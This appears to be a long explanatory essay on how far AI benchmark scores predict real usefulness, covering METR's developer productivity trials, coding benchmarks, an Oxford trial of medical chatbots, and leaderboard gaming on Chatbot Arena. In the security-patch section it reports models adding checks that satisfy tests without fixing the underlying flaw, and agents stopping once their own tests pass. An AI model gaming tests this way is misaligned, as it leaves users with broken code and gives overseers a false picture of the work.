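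Newer models show the same contrast on FrontierCode, the Cognition benchmark that penalises unrequested changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and GPT-5.5 6.3%. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, however, on the revised Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's scores seem to have fallen more than Anthropic's in this period when the grading included code quality, though the harnesses and tasks also differed.

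Large differences in test scores are more reliable than small ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed less than half as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and maintainers also accepted far fewer of its patches. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends using SWE-bench scores to rule out weak models, but not to predict whether a five-point increase will improve a team's work. METR's results support that advice.

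### Grading newer models by review

FrontierCode is the most direct attempt to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and defined the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any of these conditions scores zero.

The benchmark also addresses the `get_annotation` problem by having a language model adapt the tests when a model picks a different function name from the official fix. Models must write their own tests too, and the grader checks that these fail on the original code.

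Some of its conditions are very demanding. In one task, the model must write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text, but the patch fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, so models newer than those METR tested still fall well short of these maintainers' standards, at least on tasks chosen to be difficult. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro. Maintainers read the individual patches in METR's study, but here tests and language models grade them using rules the maintainers wrote.

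Security experts reached a similar conclusion about difficult repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities under various instructions. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some added a check that satisfied the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. The researchers picked complex vulnerabilities, so the results provide little evidence about routine bugs.

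*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers on real projects merged 73.5% of a sample of pull requests in which AI agents had reorganised existing code. That is far higher than the acceptance rate in METR's study, but the two rates measure different things. On a real project, people choose which jobs to give an agent, and someone can ask for corrections before the merge. A merge also doesn't guarantee the quality that METR's maintainers were looking for, since many of the merged changes triggered new warnings from an automated code checker.

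*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and compared them with 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix, so if 10% of human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, which could account for some of the difference. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the original change.

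Mistakes that get past the tests can also make later work harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make a series of changes to real projects, continuing from either their own earlier code or the developers' code. The share of later tasks the agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

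*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) found a much larger effect over longer sequences. Ten agents completed 95% of requests on average when each request started from human-written code, but only 51% when each of 20 consecutive requests built on the last. The agents usually stopped once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling an agent that a request had failed and allowing it one round of repair raised completion of the chained requests to 59%.

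## A randomised trial of AI tools with experienced software developers

Code that a maintainer would reject can still save time if fixing it is faster than writing the change by hand. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save programmers time. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading coding models. They expected AI to make them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Those tools are now nearly two years old, and later evidence points to a speed-up.

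### How the trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

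A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers submitted the finished code to the project's usual review and reported how long the task had taken, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

Random assignment matters because developers who choose when to use AI might use it mainly on easy tasks, which would make work with AI look faster than it is. Having the developers define the tasks in advance also helps. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

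The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty:

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε.

T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. For two tasks with the same forecast, allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. The estimate of e^β was 1.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Without adjusting for the forecast, the difference was 34%.

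| | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take: their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after weeks of using it. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task twice, so they never see how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it.

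### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, and they could not tell for the other nine. They call this analysis speculative because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

Over-optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, because developers who thought AI was helping had no reason to stop using it. They also knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they considered themselves expert in. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a developer needed to know about them was not written down. One developer said that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, and that the model had no access to this information. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions,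 and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before discarding everything and solving it by hand.

The sample of 16 developers is a weakness. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats the tasks as independent, so the result is better evidence about them than about developers in general. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the developers are typical, and they say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

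Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The slowdown did not clearly change over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did get faster, so the benefits could still come only after long practice.

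The developers also used relatively few tokens. People working in Cursor typically had a model generate at most a few thousand, whereas AISI later gave its agents budgets of millions. Better use of the same models might have sped up the developers' work.

Two other objections have less support. Screen recordings gave almost the same result as the times developers reported. Developers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less than the others, so extra work doesn't seem to explain the delay.

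Slower work isn't necessarily worse for the developer. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

### How a high score and slower work can both be true

Benchmark tasks usually come with everything a model needs to complete them, and AI tools do help people with tasks like that. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In the earlier trial, developers hired through a freelancing site wrote a basic web server 56% faster with Copilot. The program was small and self-contained, and the developers could see the tests it had to pass and didn't need to know the history of a large project.

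The trial also had a different standard for accepting code than benchmarks do. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent alone on some of the trial's tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. In the trial, a developer had to fix such problems before the task was finished. METR's maintainers later rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

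A benchmark score also leaves out the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking. In the recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study, also found that experienced developers who use agents plan the work first and check everything an agent produces.

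Whether this effort pays off depends on how fast the person is without AI. The arithmetic is the same as for laddering, except that the developer does the job by hand when the first attempt fails. If prompting, waiting and checking take c minutes, the output is usable with probability p, and the job takes T minutes by hand, AI saves time on average only if p is greater than c/T. If c is 15 minutes and p is 50%, a newcomer who needs 60 minutes by hand takes 45 minutes on average with AI, or 25% less. An expert who needs 20 minutes by hand takes 25 minutes on average with AI, or 25% more. A benchmark score is at best an estimate of p, so the same model can speed up one person and slow down another.

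### The second experiment and its missing tasks

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects and completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

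Both intervals include zero. The original developers' change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is stronger evidence, because it is about 2.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. But six of the 16 developers did not return, and the ten who did may not have been typical of the group.

METR called the data an unreliable signal and said the true speed-up was probably larger. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complains that people still shared the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

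The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to agree to work without it on about half of the tasks they submitted, chosen at random. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

AI looks less useful in the experiment if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to 30 minutes each and the other six to 114 minutes each. Using AI on all ten would reduce the total from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. But the developer doesn't want to risk having to do the first four by hand, so submits only the other six. The coin flip divides those six fairly, so the experiment correctly measures a 5%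 saving on them, but it can't measure the larger saving on the four tasks the developer held back.

The same thing happens when developers decline to take part at all. Those who expect the most from AI have the most to lose by joining, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. If those tasks would have taken the longest by hand, the measured average time without AI was too low.

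This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but in the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work on average. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested this assumption with METR's data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. That suggests the forecasts were somewhat informative, but TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the data as a whole, by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI was unusually helpful for them.

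Other faults could have biased the result in either direction. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI.

### What the 2026 evidence measures

Later studies have mostly avoided asking people to give up AI, but they measure different things. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their productivity. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard when a simple chart would do. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and the developers in METR's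 first trial had overestimated their speed-up by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses company records to study Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI among tens of thousands of engineers. It estimates that engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had other AI tools, so this is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. The study did not assign the agents at random, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value they deliver.

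Faster coding can also create delays for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. METR's trial would have missed most of this because it measured only the developer's time.

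Code output can therefore greatly overstate the gain in finished work. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate how much an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic sped up its researchers' work overall. He got a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, assuming that they had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI had not sped up the rest of their work. The estimate falls if the new code is wordier or less important than the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

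METR then studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks. In November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

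The assessment is good evidence that AI now speeds up some of the most demanding software work, but it can't show that benchmark scores predict those speedups. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines benchmark scores. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Unlike the studies above, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, compared two models on the same work, which is the comparison a buyer choosing between them needs. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, nobody had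 a reason to decline to take part for fear of working without it. But the pilot used a single task with a clear numerical target, so it was more like a benchmark than METR's first trial was.

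## A randomised trial of medical advice from chatbots

The developers in METR's trials could read and test the code a model gave them, but people who ask a chatbot about a headache usually can't check its advice this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people identify medical conditions. Three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full details of a case. Members of the public who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and people without a chatbot did so more often.

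### How the trial worked

The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including some irrelevant details. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

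The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Every participant answered two questions: which healthcare service they needed, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave each model the same scenarios and questions directly. The control group's figures in the table are estimates from the trial's published statistics.

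| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | roughly 45% | roughly 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). No group of chatbot users differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right level of care. Most people chose the wrong level, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

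In a summary on a University of Oxford website, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off searching online or using their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no advantage either way for choosing the level of care.

The 60-point gap between models and users on naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. List length could not affect the gap on level of care, which was a single choice, and that gap averaged about 12 points.

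### Where the right answer was lost

The models were less accurate in conversations with users, partly because users left out information. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of 69%, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

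The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Relevant conditions came up in 69% of conversations but in less than 34.5% of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Two users seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

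### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios and found that each model's score on a topic was largely uncorrelated with its users' results on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

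Some of this may be noise, because there were only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. The comparison mainly tests whether exam scores predict which topics users will do well on. A buyer wants to know which model will serve users best, and three models are too few to answer that properly.

The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both much better than the human participants.

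The simulated patients' scores also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario for choosing the right level of care, people scored only two to three points higher, where a perfect guide would have matched the full ten. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores, although the estimates are imprecise. Simulated patients also varied much less than real users. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

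Simulated users are also common outside medicine, including in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how closely 31 simulators resembled 451 people who took the simulated customer's place in τ-bench. It warns that developers who use an unrealistic simulator may tune their agents for the wrong behaviour.

### Old models and pretend patients

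All three models date from 2024, and newer ones answer medical questions more accurately. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol answered 97% of questions correctly (1,233 of 1,273) at low effort. But lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main problem in the Oxford trial, since the models could name a relevant condition 95% of the time.

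Newer models had more room to improve at recommending the right level of care, but the evidence that they did is weak. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models. The best was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. That test used an exam-style format that did not allow clarifying questions, so it may understate how well the product does in an ordinary chat. Both studies predate GPT-6.

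StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the participants in the Oxford trial were pretending to be patients. Someone with a real headache can describe it in ways the script doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the answer carefully than a participant paid £2.25. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain. Acting probably affected everyone's scores, but the control group was acting too, so it is less likely to explain why the chatbot users did worse.

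### Chatbots that interview the patient

The most promising objection is that a chatbot can ask for the missing information, as doctors routinely do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Benchmark cases usually include the information a doctor would have to gather.

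Ordinary chatbots have often not asked users questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a baseline assistant asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to ask them.

In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) compared diagnoses from five chatbots built on Gemini. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of the chatbots. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the participant later reported from a healthcare provider.

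The two chatbots that followed a doctor's standard questions were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions. Breda and colleagues report that accuracy was 28% higher on average with an interview than without one. This is good evidence from people with real symptoms, though only about 9% of them reported a diagnosis against which the chatbots' answers could be checked.

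However, the study scored the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion from it, and had no group without AI. Breda and colleagues blame the poor results in the Oxford trial largely on incomplete or misrepresented information from users, but the trial's figures show that more conversations failed after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than failed because it never mentioned one. At most, about half of those mentions led to a correct final answer. If that share stayed the same, a chatbot that questioned users perfectly and mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation would raise their success rate only to about 50%, slightly above the control group. If users instead recognised the right suggestion whenever it appeared in the existing conversations, the rate would rise to 69%.

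### Trials with doctors, students and clinics

Medical training should help people describe a case to a chatbot and judge its answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from using one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from −4 to 8 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one.

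Medical students gained much more from a chatbot in the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026). Among 68 students, those with a chatbot put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students probably have more to gain than doctors because they hardly know the specialty, and they can probably use the chatbot's answer better than the general public can.

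In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, by contrast, teams of students in simulated emergencies were no faster or more accurate when they used a model. Teams with the model talked to each other less and often deferred to it. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer.

How the advice is presented also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, doctors with AI advice did better overall than those without it. But neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved their performance by itself.

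The largest of these trials with clinicians took place in 16 clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, and about half of the officers had an AI tool check their notes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool used GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. One officer said it caught a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

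The trial also found that notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, but it found no clear effect on patients' health. According to ReachMD, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Because there were so few failures, the margin of error on that difference is at least 0.6 percentage points either way, so the tool could still have prevented nearly a fifth of failures.

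A chatbot produced clearer gains when it passed its findings directly to a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before their appointment or go straight in. The chatbot took each patient's history and wrote a report for the doctor. With the chatbot, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, and doctors rated care coordination at 3.69 instead of 1.73. These results cover time and satisfaction, not whether diagnoses improved. But patients didn't have to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, which is the step where the Oxford participants lost the most.

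### What a model-only score can show

A model-only score is useful for ruling models out, because a model that can't name the right condition from a complete description is unlikely to do so from a partial one. The score is more relevant when the model will receive complete information and its answer will go to someone who can judge it.

A model's performance when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will help an untrained user. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o alone was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing the level of care. The published test statistics imply that people using either model scored within about two points of the control group. With 600 responses per group, a difference anywhere near 16 points would have been obvious.

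HealthBench, the medical benchmark on which larger token budgets hardly changed scores, has the same limit. It grades the model's replies, not what patients do after reading them. As in METR's developer trial, we can only tell whether people do better with the model by comparing them with people who don't have it.

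## Rankings by user votes: Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, ranks AI models by user votes. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release took second place on the site's leaderboard. The released version ranked 32nd.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena, and now Arena) types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can choose either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't vote based on brand.

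A simple win percentage would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates all the ratings together from who beat whom. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With a 50-point lead, model A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57%, of the votes that pick a winner. A 100-point lead raises this to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Users should therefore still prefer the answer from a model that is 50 points behind in about 43% of these votes.

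Ratings also have random error. According to the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (a critique of Chatbot Arena, discussed below), the standard error for a model facing equal opponents is about 347/√n points after n votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. If two models have 3,000 votes each, a 50-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a 10-point lead easily could be.

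The votes do contain a stable signal. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, even though the voters and their prompts changed.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

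Meta advertised "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417 in its launch post, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

Meta had partly disclosed the change. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the entry's name included "Experimental", and that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not explain that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

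Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said that Meta's reading of the site's policy was not what Arena expected from companies, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena promised to update its rules to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

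Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models that ranked above it.

The voters probably preferred the experimental version's answers. Its score was misleading, like o3's announced score on FrontierMath, because customers could not get the model that earned it. The votes also don't show whether that version would have been better at people's work. The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model.

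Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, now allows a company to list a score shortly before a model's public release only if the company confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Companies could also test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often they did this. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,900 match-ups from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for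 images.

These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong and 14 of the private models could not be identified. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and that Cohere had complained to Arena about how rarely its own model appeared.

Publishing only the best of several results raises a model's score on average, even if every variant is the same, because ratings vary by chance. If a company submits identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and each copy gets 3,000 votes, the better of two will score 1204 on average, and the best of 27 will score about 1213.

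The table shows the average gain in points from publishing only the best result. In the last column, the variants' true ratings differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example.

| Variants tested | Identical, 1,000 votes each | Identical, 3,000 votes each | Different, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 42 |
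| 50 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

Most of the gain in the last column reflects a real preference among Arena's voters. With 27 variants, about 38 of the 42 points come from picking a variant that voters prefer, and the other four come from luck. Collecting more votes would remove only the four points due to luck.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

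### Unequal access to Arena's data

A company whose model appears on Arena can see the prompts that users send it, so it gets more data when its model appears more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. One Google model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's match-ups in their sample, compared with a maximum of 3.4% for any model from the nonprofit Allen AI.

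To see whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the one trained on 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. But scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

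### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. It mainly objected to a simulation of private testing, saying the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. The objection has some merit, because the size of the gain depends heavily on that spread. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text but still about 100 points from ten in a summary box.

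Arena estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each add about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. The table gives a similar gain of 14 points for identical variants, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds. They disagree about the larger gain from testing variants that really differ. Arena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the company releases the variant it picked. But a rival that submits one model gets no such choice, and the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other work.

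Arena also said, correctly, that the difference between the scores for two identical copies of Aya was within the margin of error. But a company that can hide its lower score benefits from that kind of error.

Another dispute was partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for all open models. The paper's current figures for open-weight and fully open-source models total 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.

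It is less clear whether companies had equal access. Arena says it published its policy on private testing in March 2024, lets any developer submit as many variants as Arena's systems can handle, and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues say only a few companies seemed to know they could test many variants at once. The two sides also disagree about the value of Arena data. Arena rejects the ArenaHard result because the test did not use human votes, while Singh and colleagues reply that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's.

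Arena agreed to label some scores as provisional and to mark retired models clearly, but it did not adopt the paper's most important recommendation, to publish every variant's score. Under the 2026 rules, companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't want. Arena treats the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. The new votes remove the points a model gained by luck in private testing, but the company still has the advantage of choosing among many variants.

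### Corrections for style, and votes on longer work

Arena now adjusts its ratings for style, such as length and formatting. Arena does this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. With one measure of style, x, the chance that a voter prefers A becomes

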